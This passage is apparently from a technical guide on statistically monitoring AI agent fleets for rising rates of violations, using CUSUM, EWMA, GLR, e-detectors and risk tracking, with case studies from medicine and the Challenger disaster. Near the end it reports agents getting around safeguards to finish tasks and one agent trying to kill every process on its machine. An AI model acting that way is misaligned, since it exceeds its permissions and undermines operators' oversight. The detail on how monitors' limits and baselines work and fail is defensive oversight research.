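| 0.025 | 50.2 | 29.0 | 30.8 |
| 0.05 | 30.7 | 19.1 | 19.5 |
| 0.1 | 18.5 | 12.9 | 12.7 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.4 |

Memory helps most when the rise is slow, and the Shewhart chart, which has none, is fastest on the steepest rise. The fleet's rise of 0.014 standard deviations a day is slower than any in the table. The results also come from normally distributed data and charts that detect changes in both directions, so the exact delays don't apply to the fleet.

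The forecast chart was designed for trends, but it was no faster than the ordinary EWMA on the slowest rise in this table. Giving the EWMA a longer memory (λ = 0.01) didn't help much either. It took 33.4 periods to raise an alarm at that slope, because it gives so much weight to data from before the change.

One of Abreu and Schaffer's tables may have a misaligned column. It shows a much shorter delay, 24.8 periods, for a chart that smooths the data twice, but the next two entries in the column are identical, and the figures fit the other tables better if the column is shifted by a row. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) concludes that double and triple smoothing are not worth the effort. An ordinary EWMA with a suitable λ has about the same false-alarm rate and is faster at detecting changes that begin after the chart has been running for a while.

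The choice between an EWMA and a CUSUM matters less than having one of them. *Robust Adaptive Control Charts* (2019) compared charts on sudden shifts at similar false-alarm rates. A variant of the CUSUM was best for a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, an EWMA for shifts of 0.3 to 1, and a Shewhart chart for a shift of 1.5. Srivastava and Wu proved in *Comparison of EWMA, CUSUM and Shiryayev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting a Shift* that an EWMA is less efficient than a CUSUM for a lasting shift when false alarms are very rare.

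### When the size or slope is unknown

A CUSUM needs a target increase to detect, and *CGR-CUSUM*, a paper on monitoring the failure of medical implants, warns that choosing the wrong one can delay detection. One remedy is to run several CUSUMs at once, perhaps for increases of 50%, 100% and 300%. For the fleet, their k values would be 2.47, 2.89 and 4.33. Each chart adds false alarms, so the charts need higher alarm levels than a single chart would.

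A generalised likelihood ratio, or GLR, searches over all sizes and starting dates. For every possible starting date, the operator adds up the events since then, X, and the number expected at the old rate, m. If X is greater than m, the evidence for an increase of the best-fitting size is

X ln(X/m) − (X − m)

The rule raises an alarm if the largest of these values exceeds a limit. Suppose the fleet had 24 events in the last 7 days, when 14 were expected, and 90 in the last 30 days, when 60 were expected. The value is 2.9 for the week and 6.5 for the month, so the rule compares 6.5 with the limit. A value of 6.5 means the month's count is about 660 times as likely at the best-fitting rate as at the old one. The limit has to allow for the number of periods and rates the rule tries, since the best of many fits will often be good by chance.

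The same method can search over slopes instead of sizes by finding, for each starting date, the straight-line rise that best fits the later counts. *Comparisons of control schemes for monitoring the means of processes* (Zou, Liu and Wang, 2009) compared this rule with four others, including a CUSUM and an EWMA, on linear drift. This rule performed best overall when false alarms were very rare. At more practical false-alarm rates, a version of the EWMA that searches over many values of λ also detected both slow and fast drifts well.

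GLR rules take more computing than a CUSUM because they re-examine many starting dates every day. The extra computing was once a serious obstacle, but it is trivial for a few hundred daily counts. Knoth argues that routine monitoring should use GLR rules more.

### Tests for a trend

All these rules except the one about increases in a row need a baseline. An operator without a reliable one can still ask whether recent counts are rising. Poisson regression fits the model

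expected events on day t = exposure × e^(a + bt)

and tests whether the growth rate b is above zero. The operator can also use the number of events expected for the mix of work in place of exposure.

A trend test needs no baseline, but it is less sensitive to a slow rise than a comparison with a known starting rate. In the example fleet, the trend test's average score is only about 1.3 standard errors after 50 days of the rise and 3.3 after 100. Comparing the total count with the known starting rate would give about 2.5 and 7. The comparison gives higher scores because it also uses the fact that nearly every day has been above the old rate, whereas a trend test uses only the increase from earlier days to later ones.

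The Mann–Kendall test makes fewer assumptions. It compares every day with every later day (4,950 pairs for 100 days), adding 1 if the later count is higher and subtracting 1 if it is lower. Because only the order of the counts matters, one day with 40 events cannot create a trend by itself, and the rise does not have to follow a straight line. The fleet's average score after 100 days is about 3 standard errors, so the test is only slightly less sensitive than Poisson regression. It works poorly for very rare events, because most pairs are ties between days with no events. If use varies, the operator has to compare rates instead of counts.

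A trend test also has to cover the right period. If the rate was flat for a year and then rose for two months, a line through all 14 months will be nearly flat. A sudden jump can also produce a significant slope, so a positive result doesn't prove that the rise was gradual. Trend tests therefore suit a monthly or quarterly review better than a daily alarm, and running one every day requires the corrections in the next section.

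### Bristol and Shipman

Two British medical scandals provide a test of such charts on real harm. The first involved deaths after children's heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary. In the second, Harold Shipman, a family doctor, murdered at least 215 of his patients before his arrest in 1998.

Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, used past records to find out when a chart could have raised an alarm. They studied operations on children under one year old in Bristol from 1984 to 1995, deaths among Shipman's patients aged 65 and over from 1979 to 1997, and adult heart operations by a team of surgeons in London. Their test adds up evidence as a risk-adjusted CUSUM does, comparing deaths with the number expected for such patients. In its classical form, the test stops when the sum crosses an upper or lower boundary, and the sum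 does not restart at zero.

The chart could have raised an alarm in Bristol after the 1991 Cardiac Surgical Register was published, four years before the data end. The chart showed no significant departure from expected results among the London surgeons. For Shipman, the alarm would have come in either 1985 or 1997, depending on the data source and the comparison group. That 12-year gap is far larger than any difference between alarm rules in the simulations above.

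*Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) describes the earlier date as theoretical, because nobody had data on the death rates of individual doctors. Even the better chart would have raised an alarm only after 64 confirmed murders, but about 150 more came later.

According to Thomas in *Could maths have caught Shipman?*, excess deaths among Shipman's patients also rose over time, from about 10 a year in the early 1990s to nearly 40 in 1998. On a scale where a normal doctor averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, his yearly score rose from 1.7 to 6.6. A yearly three-sigma limit would usually have missed the earlier excess, but a cumulative chart could have added it up across years.

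The public inquiry into the murders commissioned a study of whether such monitoring was practical. Researchers at Imperial College London calculated CUSUMs for 1,009 family doctors from 1993 to 1999. Death rates still varied more than 30-fold between doctors after the researchers adjusted for patients' ages, so they widened the range they treated as normal to allow for differences they could not measure. Twelve doctors crossed the alarm level, including Shipman. Spiegelhalter and Best report that a substantial proportion of the other 11 doctors' patient deaths occurred in care homes, which probably explained their high rates.

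A continuous chart can reveal changes that yearly reviews hide. *Cumulative risk adjusted mortality chart for detecting changes in death rate* found that risk-adjusted death rates for heart surgery did not differ significantly between calendar years, but the cumulative chart crossed its 99% limits twice. These crossings are weaker evidence than they seem, because a chart checked after every operation has many chances to cross its limits, and one or both crossings may have been false alarms.

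Hospitals in England have used CUSUMs for routine monitoring since 2007. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Bottle and colleagues, 2018) studied 172 alerts about high death rates for particular diagnoses or procedures. The typical group had about 2 expected deaths a month, so the charts faced the same problem as the example fleet, but over months instead of days. In the year before an alert, the ratio of observed to expected deaths rose by an average of 5% a month. This shows that CUSUMs can fire on gradual rises in practice, though the rise is partly a selection effect, because an alert tends to come just after a run of unlucky months. Cecil and colleagues estimate that chance alone may have caused up to 19% of the alerts generated.

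### What carries over to agents

An operator can apply the same method directly to agents by estimating the expected number of events for each day's work, adding up the excess, and choosing an alarm level from the false-alarm rate it will accept. Agents also produce data much faster than doctors do. Deaths among Shipman's patients were available for analysis by year, whereas the fleet runs 10,000 sessions a day.

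Measurements are less reliable for agents than for doctors, because an agent's violation is counted only if a judge and a reviewer recognise it, whereas a death is unmistakable and gets registered. A new model may also have no good comparison except its predecessor, while a doctor can be compared with thousands of colleagues doing similar work. The 12-year gap in Shipman's alarm dates suggests that operators should put more effort into estimating the expected rate and counting violations accurately than into choosing between a CUSUM and an EWMA.

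Agents are also less independent than doctors, because sessions that share a model, a tool or a memory can fail together. Xie recommends looking for changes in behaviour given what came before instead of treating each score as independent. Suppose the fleet has one fault a day on average and each fault causes two events. The average is still 2 events a day, but a day with 7 or more now occurs by chance once in 53 days, compared with once in 220 if events were independent. The CUSUM's guarantee of 256 days no longer holds either. The operator can count all events from one fault as a single incident, or set the alarm level from the variation in past counts, as the Imperial College researchers did for differences between doctors.

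At equal false-alarm rates, the rules most likely to fire first are:

| How the rate changes | Rule likely to fire first | What the rule needs |
|---|---|---|
| One very bad day, or a jump to many times the old rate | Daily limit | A fixed baseline |
| A lasting jump of about the size the operator expected | CUSUM tuned to that size | A fixed baseline and a target size |
| A lasting jump of unknown size | GLR over many sizes, or several CUSUMs | A fixed baseline and higher alarm levels |
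| A slow, steady rise | CUSUM or EWMA, or GLR over slopes if false alarms must be very rare | A fixed baseline from before the rise |
| A slow start followed by rapid growth | CUSUM tuned to a small increase, plus a daily limit | A fixed baseline and a shared false-alarm budget |
| A slow rise with no reliable baseline | Poisson regression, or Mann–Kendall if the counts are erratic | Several months of comparable counts |

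## Checking every day without constant false alarms

A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm has that chance every time someone runs it. If the example fleet's operator tests each day's count separately, the chance of at least one false alarm after n days is 1 − 0.95^n. That comes to 51% after two weeks and 99% after three months.

Testing the growing total instead of each day's count makes false alarms build up more slowly, because today's total shares most of its data with yesterday's, but it doesn't prevent them. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the total will eventually be further from its expected value than any fixed number of standard errors. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated this with an ordinary statistical bound that should be wrong 10% of the time. The bound had that error rate when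 they checked it once at a sample size chosen in advance, but when they rechecked it as data arrived, the share of runs with a false alarm quickly passed 10%. The rolling z-test that gave false alarms on 75% of Li's unchanged streams failed for the same reason.

One fix is to divide the allowed error among all future checks, giving half to the first, a quarter to the second and so on. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried this too, but the later shares became so small that the bound stopped tightening as data accumulated. Shares that shrank more slowly worked better, but a method designed for continuous checking was more sensitive than either.

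### Two guarantees

Methods for repeated checking offer one of two guarantees. One limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, for example to 5% over the whole life of the monitor. The other sets a minimum for the average time to a false alarm, such as 256 days. The second is much weaker, because a method can meet it and still be certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

A limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm suits a question that the operator asks once, such as whether a new version misbehaves more than the old one. For monitoring with no planned end, a minimum average time between false alarms is usually more useful, because the operator will investigate each alarm and restart the chart, and needs to know how many false alarms the staff will have to handle. Limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm is a stronger guarantee, but it makes late changes harder to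 detect. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo explain in *E-detectors* (2022) that the detection delay then typically grows with the logarithm of the time from the start of monitoring to the change.

If false alarms come at random, with an average of 256 days between them, the chance of one in the first 30 days is about 11%.

### A bet against the starting rate

An e-process is a running measure of evidence that starts at 1 and never becomes negative. If nothing is wrong, its average value is at most 1 whenever the operator chooses to stop. For event counts, the operator can build one from the likelihood ratio in the previous section, where a day with x events was 2^x × e^(−2) times as likely at 4 events a day as at 2. Multiplying these daily factors gives

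E = 2^(total events) × e^(−2 × number of days)

This is the value of a bet against "the rate is still 2". It works like the bets in the previous section, except that a single unit of play money is staked on the first day and left running. A day with two events multiplies the money by 0.54, and a day with five multiplies it by 4.3. On average, the bet breaks even if the rate is still 2 and loses money if the rate is below 2.

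Ville's inequality limits how often such a bet can do well by luck:

chance that E ever reaches 1/α ≤ α

With α = 5%, the chance of a false alarm, in which E ever reaches 20 although the risk has not risen, is at most 1 in 20. If many operators played this fair game and each cashed out on reaching 20, no more than 5% could succeed, because otherwise their winnings alone would bring the average above 1. An operator can therefore check every hour, or only after a worrying news story, and decide each time whether to continue, without raising the chance of a false alarm above 5%. If the rate had been 4 from the start, E would take about five days on average to reach 20.

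This kind of bet works well for a staged release. Suppose the operator randomly assigns half of all sessions to a new version. If the two versions are equally safe, each independent event is equally likely to come from either. The operator can multiply the stake by 4/3 for each event on the new version and by 2/3 for each event on the old one. This bet stays fair even if the fleet's overall rate changes from day to day. If the new version has twice the old rate, the stake reaches 20 after about 53 events, or 18 days for the example fleet. *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes* (2024) develops e-processes for comparing two streams of events whose rates vary over time.

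Drug regulators face a similar question after a drug goes on sale. *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (2015) describes a test that compares all the adverse events so far with the number expected among the people who took the drug. The test uses the size of excess that best fits the data, because an older version required choosing the size in advance and was very sensitive to that choice. Counting from the beginning suits drugs because a harmful drug is usually harmful from the first dose.

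### How quiet days hide a later rise

E responds slowly when a fleet's rate rises after months of normal operation. While the rate is 2 a day, the logarithm of E changes by 2 ln 2 − 2 = −0.61 a day on average, so after 100 days at that rate it has fallen by about 61. If the rate then doubles overnight, the logarithm rises by an average of 4 ln 2 − 2 = 0.77 a day and takes about 79 days to get back to zero. E reaches 20 about four days later, by which time the doubling has caused more than 160 extra events.

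The example fleet's slow rise would take even longer. If it began after 100 quiet days, E would return to its starting value around day 148 of the rise, when the fleet averages almost 5 events a day. The CUSUM in the previous section typically fires around day 50.

Ville's inequality still holds throughout, but E tests the wrong hypothesis, that the rate has been 4 since the first day. The 100 quiet days are strong evidence against that. The operator wants to know whether the rate has changed at some point, so the test must be able to start accumulating evidence afresh.

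### Allowing for any starting date

The solution is to place a new bet every morning, as in the previous section's argument for the CUSUM. A bet placed on the morning of the doubling has no losses to recover. Two rules combine these bets:

Shiryaev–Roberts: M = (yesterday's M + 1) × today's factor

CUSUM: M = max(yesterday's M, 1) × today's factor

Shiryaev–Roberts adds up all the bets, while CUSUM keeps only the most successful one. Shin and colleagues call both e-detectors. If nothing has changed, an e-detector's average value is at most the average number of days elapsed, whenever the operator stops. An alarm at M = 256 therefore gives the same 256-day guarantee as before.

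After a doubling, the logarithm of the new bet has to grow from 0 to ln 256, or 5.5. At 0.77 a day, this takes about a week, whether the change comes on day 10 or day 1,000. Making false alarms rarer adds little delay. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) explains that the best possible delay grows with the logarithm of the average time to a false alarm. In the example fleet, making false alarms ten times rarer adds about three days to the time needed to detect a doubling.

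With the same limit, Shiryaev–Roberts always raises an alarm at least as early as CUSUM, because a sum of bets is never smaller than the best of them, but it also raises more false alarms. When Halme and Koivunen set both rules to average 1,000 observations between false alarms, CUSUM had the shorter delay in the worst case, when the change came at the very start, but Shiryaev–Roberts detected later changes faster.

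An operator who does not know how large the rise will be can average several e-detectors, for example ones for increases of 50%, 100% and 300%. The average is also an e-detector, so the limit can stay at 256. If the rate doubles, averaging these three delays the alarm by at most about a day and a half compared with using only the detector for a 100% increase.

E-detectors can also monitor scores whose distribution is unknown. Shin and colleagues applied one to the points margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, assuming only that no margin exceeded 80 points. They designed it to detect a rise in the average margin from −1 or lower to above +1, with an average of at least 1,000 games between false alarms. The detector fired in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

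An operator who wants to limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm can still allow for any starting date by dividing one unit of betting money among all possible dates. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) gives an example in which day j receives a share of 1/(j(j + 1)). With a 5% limit, detecting a doubling in the fleet would take about 16 days if it happened on day 100, and about 22 days if it happened on day 1,000. This is much faster than the single bet's 83 days, but slower than the week that an e-detector needs.

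### When the bet is no longer fair

These guarantees require each day's factor to average at most 1, given everything that happened before. If the true starting rate is 2.3 instead of 2, the factor averages 1.35 and the guarantee no longer holds. A cautious operator can bet against an upper estimate of the rate instead. After 60 events in 30 days, a 95% upper bound is about 2.5 events a day. Betting against this bound restores the guarantee if the true rate is no higher, but detecting a rise to 4 then takes about two weeks instead of one. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) develops methods for cases where the distributions before and after the change are both unknown.

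Clustered events, which also broke the CUSUM's guarantee, are a more serious problem. If each fault causes two events, the factor averages 2.7 even though the fleet still has 2 events a day. Xie points to other sources of dependence in deployed language models, such as users who adapt to earlier replies and tools whose results feed into later prompts. An e-process can handle such dependence, but only if the expected count accounts for earlier sessions.

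### Tracking the risk of a deployed model

Podkopaev and Ramdas applied continuous checking to models after release. They wanted to ignore harmless changes in the data and raise an alarm only when a model's average loss, which they call its risk, rises by more than a chosen tolerance. For a model that classifies images, the risk could be the share of images it gets wrong.

The method uses a labelled sample to calculate an upper bound on the risk before release. It also calculates a lower bound on the average risk since release, and raises an alarm when this lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance. Both bounds allow for chance, and the lower bound holds at all times simultaneously.

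In one experiment, the researchers distorted images of handwritten digits and tested whether the model's error rate had risen by 10 percentage points. Only shifting the digits within the image consistently raised it that much, although the shift would hardly bother a person. In another experiment, only the densest of three levels of artificial fog consistently reduced a model's reliability below the accepted level.

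The method needs true labels for at least some live cases, though they can arrive late. It also assumes that cases are independent and that the loss has a known maximum, but it allows the risk to drift in any way.

The average since release has the same weakness as a single bet placed on the first day. Suppose the operator tolerates an average of up to 3 events a day, and the fleet's rate doubles from 2 to 4 after 100 quiet days. The average since release does not exceed 3 until another 100 days have passed. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy: start a new test at every step and raise an alarm when any test fires. Each test then has to be very strict, because starting a new 5% test every day guarantees an average of only 20 days between false alarms. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also applies change detection to deployed models, and its method detects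 larger increases in risk sooner.

### Combining a cheap judge with a few expert labels

True labels are expensive, so later work combines a small number of them with many judgements from a model. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, estimate the risk at each step as

judge's average on unlabelled cases + average of (true result − judge's result) on labelled cases

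If the judge finds errors in 12% of unlabelled answers, and experts find errors 3 percentage points more often than the judge in the labelled ones, the estimate is 15%. Adding the 3-point difference removes the judge's bias on average, however bad the judge is. A better judge makes the estimate less variable, so the alarm can fire sooner. The method also adjusts how much it relies on the judge, using only earlier data.

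In their test on a language model, Zhang and colleagues had Qwen2-VL-2B answer benchmark questions, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled answers per step. From step 200, they gave it questions that a larger model had got wrong. The average risk since the start passed the accepted level at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at around step 500, compared with 530 for labels alone. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the alarm came at about step 450.

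Measured from step 280, the delay therefore fell by about 12% in the main comparison and by about a third with GPT-4.1. The paper's default settings allow up to a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm. Most operators would want a stricter limit, which would lengthen every delay. The method needs independent cases, a loss with a known maximum and at least one true label at every step, although the paper calls its guarantee "assumption-free".

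Very rare events are harder to monitor. If experts labelled a random one in 16 of the example fleet's sessions, they would read 625 transcripts a day and find an event about once every eight days. The operator would instead have to sample flagged sessions more often than others and correct for the difference in sampling rates, as with the risky tasks in tests before release.

Li's monitor combines two judges in a similar way, with a strong judge in place of the experts. In one version, the chance that the strong judge checks an answer rises as evidence of a decline accumulates. The guarantee still holds because this chance depends only on earlier results. This version cost 21% to 28% as much as checking every answer with the strong judge, but took longer to detect a decline. For the smallest declines, it did no better than checking a fixed share of answers at the same cost.

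*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) cites a finding that this kind of correction saves at most half of the expert labels when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. An operator whose judge is about as capable as its agents should therefore expect to need at least half as many expert labels as it would without a judge.

### A thousand charts at once

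A large operator might track 50 behaviours in each of 20 kinds of work, which requires 1,000 charts. If each chart gives a false alarm every 256 days on average, the operator gets about four a day. The example fleet is too small to divide among so many charts, since with only 2 events a day, a typical chart would get one event every 500 days.

The simplest remedy is a stricter limit on every chart. For all the charts together to give one false alarm every 256 days, each must average 256,000 days between false alarms. This would raise the CUSUM limit in the previous section from 8 to about 18. A doubling of the event rate would then take about nine days longer to detect on a chart with 2 events a day, and about nine months longer on one with 2 events a month.

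The operator can also control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the charts they report as changed. Dandapanthula and Ramdas show that no rule with a finite average time to a false alarm can keep this rate below 100% in every situation. If nothing has changed, an operator who acts on the first alarm reports only false alarms, however long the first one took.

They therefore divide the error rate by the average time spent monitoring and call the result "error over patience". Their rule ranks the charts by evidence and lowers the limit when more charts have strong evidence. Suppose the operator monitors 1,000 charts and wants a false discovery rate of at most 5% for any report within 90 days. If only one chart has strong evidence, it must reach a Shiryaev–Roberts value of 1.8 million, but if ten do, each must reach only 180,000.

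Dandapanthula and Ramdas tested this on 100 simulated data streams over 400 steps, with either 10 or 50 of them changing at step 101:

| Limit | Chance of any false alarm when nothing changes | Steps to identify 80% of 10 changed streams | Steps to identify 80% of 50 changed streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment for the number of streams | 97% | 61 | 68 |
| Equally strict for every stream | 3% | 104 | 112 |
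| Lower when several streams have strong evidence | 3% | 85 | 77 |

The flexible limit helps most when many charts change together, as they might after a new model release. If only one chart rises, the flexible limit is as strict as the fixed one.

Some other methods control the false discovery rate on any date chosen in advance, but not for an operator who reports as soon as an alarm fires. In the same study, an older method of this kind, designed for a rate of 5%, produced a false report in 91% of runs where nothing had changed. Methods that also protect an operator who reports at the first alarm, but don't allow for monitoring time, tend to miss late changes. Halme and Koivunen explain that some of them raise their limits as time passes, so detecting a late change takes much more evidence.

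Pooling reduces the number of charts by adding up events across kinds of work. Suppose a behaviour occurs twice a day in each of 20 kinds of work. If the rate rises by 10% everywhere, evidence accumulates 20 times as fast in a pooled chart as in each separate one, so the pooled chart could detect the rise in about a month instead of a year and a half. But if the rate doubles in only one kind of work, the total rises from 40 to 42 a day, and evidence accumulates about 16 times more slowly in the pooled chart than in the chart for that kind of work. Li's pooled monitor had the same weakness, even when the strong judge checked 30% of the answers.

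Halme and Koivunen compared more elaborate ways of combining 100 streams. Methods designed to detect a change in a few streams were fastest when only one had changed. As more streams changed, these methods lost their advantage, while a method suited to small changes in many streams improved.

An operator who doesn't know how widely a problem will spread can use both pooled and separate charts, and divide the allowed false-alarm rate between them. To average one false alarm every 256 days in total, the operator could set a pooled chart to average one every 512 days and each of 1,000 separate charts to average one every 512,000 days. If the pooled chart has 2 expected events a day, it will detect a doubling less than a day later than if it had the full allowed rate. The operator can also give a larger share of that rate to the charts for the most harmful behaviours, so that those alarms come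 sooner.

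## From an alarm to a decision

An alarm means that the recent counts would be unusual if nothing had changed. It doesn't show why the counts are high, and it may be false. Suppose the example fleet's rate doubles about once a year, and the operator finds and fixes the cause each time. About 7 in 10 alarms would be real with the CUSUM that gives a false alarm every 900 days, compared with fewer than 4 in 10 with a daily limit of 7 events, which gives a false alarm every 220 days.

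If the events can cause severe or permanent damage, the operator should restrict the agents first and investigate afterwards. Otherwise, the operator can begin by investigating the explanations that are easiest to check.

### Checking the count and the judge

In the slow rise, the CUSUM typically fires around day 50. By then, the fleet has had about 81 events in the latest 30 days, compared with 60 at the starting rate. The 21 extra events may have a trivial explanation. One broken tool may have caused 15 of them in an afternoon. Reviewers may have cleared two weeks of old flags in a day and recorded the review date instead of the session date. The logging system may also have lost sessions, which would make the rate look higher than it is.

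Next, the operator reruns the judge on the anchor set and the known cases to see whether the judge has changed. User reports provide a separate check. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. If complaints have risen along with confirmed events, a change in the judge is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

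They also recommend keeping records of what agents did, how their tasks and permissions changed, and who approved changes to the system. With a dated list of these changes, the operator can see what happened shortly before the counts began to rise.

### Finding what drives the rise

The operator then compares observed with expected events for each version, kind of work, customer and tool. Suppose 30% of sessions ran on a new version, so 18 of the 60 expected events should have come from it. It had 37, while the old version had 44 against an expected 42. The new version is therefore the most likely cause of the excess.

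Searching through many groups will often turn up one that looks suspicious even when none has a higher risk. If 20 customers each have 3 expected events, the chance that at least one has 7 or more by luck is about 49%. The operator should therefore use the data behind the alarm to choose a suspect, and later data to test it. The new version would have 9 expected events in the next 15 days, which gives the operator about an 80% chance of confirming a doubling in its event rate.

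If the rate has risen by a similar proportion in every group, the cause is probably something the groups share, such as the judge, a common instruction or a memory that all the agents read. Rerunning the frozen test tasks can show whether the agents themselves have changed.

### Choosing a response

The main responses differ in how much useful work they stop:

| Response | When it is suitable | Main drawback |
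|---|---|---|
| Closer review | The events are minor or reversible, and the cause is unclear | Agents continue to cause events |
| Fewer permissions | Most events depend on one permission, such as network access | Some legitimate tasks become impossible |
| Rollback | One version or prompt accounts for the rise | The old version may have faults of its own |
| Halt | The harm is severe, or nothing milder has worked | All the work stops |

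A rough calculation can help the operator choose. Suppose removing network access would stop $2,000 worth of work a day, or $28,000 over a two-week investigation. If the slow rise is real, leaving access in place during an investigation that starts on day 50 would allow about 16 extra events. At $1,000 each, they would cost $16,000, which is less than the lost work, so the operator can leave access in place. At $10,000 each, they would cost $160,000, and the operator should remove access at once, even if the alarm has only an even chance of being real.

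Closer review can make the problem look worse, because reviewers who search harder confirm more events. The operator should record these extra events separately and keep using the usual review procedure for the chart.

OpenAI took several of these steps with its long-running model. Besides the pause, new tests and extra training described earlier, it added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it until the user has looked at it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention of safeguards in the following weeks. It did not say how many sessions ran in those weeks, so outsiders cannot tell how much the rate fell.

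Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, welcomed the pause and OpenAI's openness about it, but he did not accept monitoring as a medium- or long-term answer for models that get around restrictions to finish a task. A response that only catches more attempts leaves the operator dependent on the monitor, so the operator needs to chart the attempts separately.

### Restarting the chart

After responding to the alarm, the operator resets the CUSUM to zero but keeps the old reference rate. Raising that rate to match the recent counts would make a failed repair look like normal operation.

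It also takes time to tell whether a repair has worked. If the rate had reached 4 events a day and the repair brought it back to 2, about five days of counts would normally show the fall. If the operator had acted on day 50, when the rate was 3, a fall to 2 would take about 15 days to show. IT Brief Australia reports that one change at OpenAI made similar incidents less frequent but did not end them. An operator can detect such a partial improvement only by continuing to count.

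Lucas and Crosier proposed in 1982 that a CUSUM should restart at half its alarm level instead of zero. If the repair has failed and the fleet still has 4 events a day, restarting at 4 instead of 0 shortens the average wait for the next alarm from about seven days to four. If the repair has worked, the sum soon falls back to zero, but a false alarm is slightly more likely in the first few days.

### How staff time limits sensitivity

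The operator has a limited number of people to read the judge's flags and investigate the alarms. Suppose a flag takes 20 minutes to review and the fleet's reviewers can handle 30 a day. The original judge produces about 12 flags a day, so the reviewers can read every flag and confirm 1.8 events a day.

The operator now makes the judge more sensitive. It catches 95% of events instead of 90%, but wrongly flags 1% of clean sessions instead of 0.1%. There are now about 102 flags a day, and reviewers, who check 30 of them at random, confirm only 0.56 events a day on average. Noticing a doubling would take about 16 days instead of five, even though the judge catches more events, because reviewers don't see most of the flags.

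Automated triage, like OpenAI's layers of automated review, can reduce reviewers' workload, but it takes computing power. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the models it monitors. Each automated stage can also discard real events, so the operator has to test the whole chain on known cases.

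Investigations take staff time too. If the staff can handle one false alarm a month and the operator has ten charts, each chart can give only about one false alarm every 300 days. Hiring twice as many investigators would allow twice as many false alarms, but a chart with 2 events a day would then detect a doubling of the event rate less than a day sooner. A chart with 2 events a month would detect it about 27 days sooner. For common events, the operator would gain more by hiring people to review flags.

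### Normalisation of deviance

Sometimes the alarm is real and the staff have time to respond, but they have come to regard the higher rate as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, her 1996 book about the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to close a joint in a booster rocket, and hot gas escaped through it. Engineers had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights. The design did not allow for any damage, but each time the engineers analysed the damage, concluded that the safety margin was still adequate, and cleared the shuttle to fly. Each decision served as a precedent for the next. Vaughan found that NASA and its contractor had mostly followed their own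 procedures, including formal reviews before every launch.

The damage had also become more frequent. According to the presidential commission that investigated the accident, these joints had only one such problem in the first nine flights. From early 1984, when NASA raised the pressure used in a leak test, more than half of the flights had one. NASA imposed a formal launch constraint because of the O-rings, then waived it six times in a row. The commission concluded that NASA and the contractor had accepted a growing risk apparently because they "got away with it last time".

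On the evening before the launch, engineers argued that cold made the seals less safe. Their temperature comparison left out flights without O-ring damage, so it could not show how often damage occurred at different temperatures. When the commission included every flight, it found damage on 3 of the 20 flights at about 19 °C or warmer, and on all four at about 17 °C or colder. The launch was planned for near-freezing temperatures.

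Earlier successes were also weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, 24 flights without a disaster were compatible with a risk of up to about 12% per flight. Operators of agents can also mistake a period without incidents for strong evidence of safety. If the example fleet permanently destroys data twice a year on average, it has a 61% chance of getting through a quarter without any such loss. If that rate doubled, the chance would still be 37%.

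### How it can happen in monitoring

In 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in an essay called *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Simon Willison discusses the essay in a piece with the same title. He is particularly worried about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. He doubts that people will take this weakness seriously without a prominent case of economic harm.

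Willison describes organisations that ignore safety protocols or relax their standards, get away with it, and make the unsafe attitude part of their culture. Vaughan's account is more troubling for a monitoring team, because the engineers she describes did not need to ignore the protocols. The team can follow every procedure and still accept a higher rate, because the procedures allow it to change the limits, definitions and baseline.

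Raising the limit is the simplest way to make alarms less frequent. If staff raise the example fleet's daily limit from 7 to 10 after the rate has doubled, the rule fires about once in four months instead of every nine days, even though the fleet is doing twice as much harm as before.

Redefining an event has the same effect. If reviewers gradually start classing half of the fleet's 4 daily events as expected behaviour, the confirmed count returns to 2. Much depends on the reviewers' judgement. In one case from OpenAI's replay, an agent whose commands kept hanging tried to kill every process it was allowed to kill on its machine, but the command timed out before it ran. OpenAI counted this as low-severity. That may be right for a single machine with little on it, but an operator that grades attempts by their results will keep calling them minor until one succeeds.

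Resetting the baseline after each rise hides the increase on the chart (see the section on baselines). Even if the chart stays the same, people can respond less to each new alarm, for example by investigating the first for a week but only glancing at the screen for the tenth.

### Is this happening with agents?

The argument that it is relies mostly on analogy. Testing it would require a long record of an operator's event rates and of every change to its limits, definitions and baselines. No operator appears to have published such a record.

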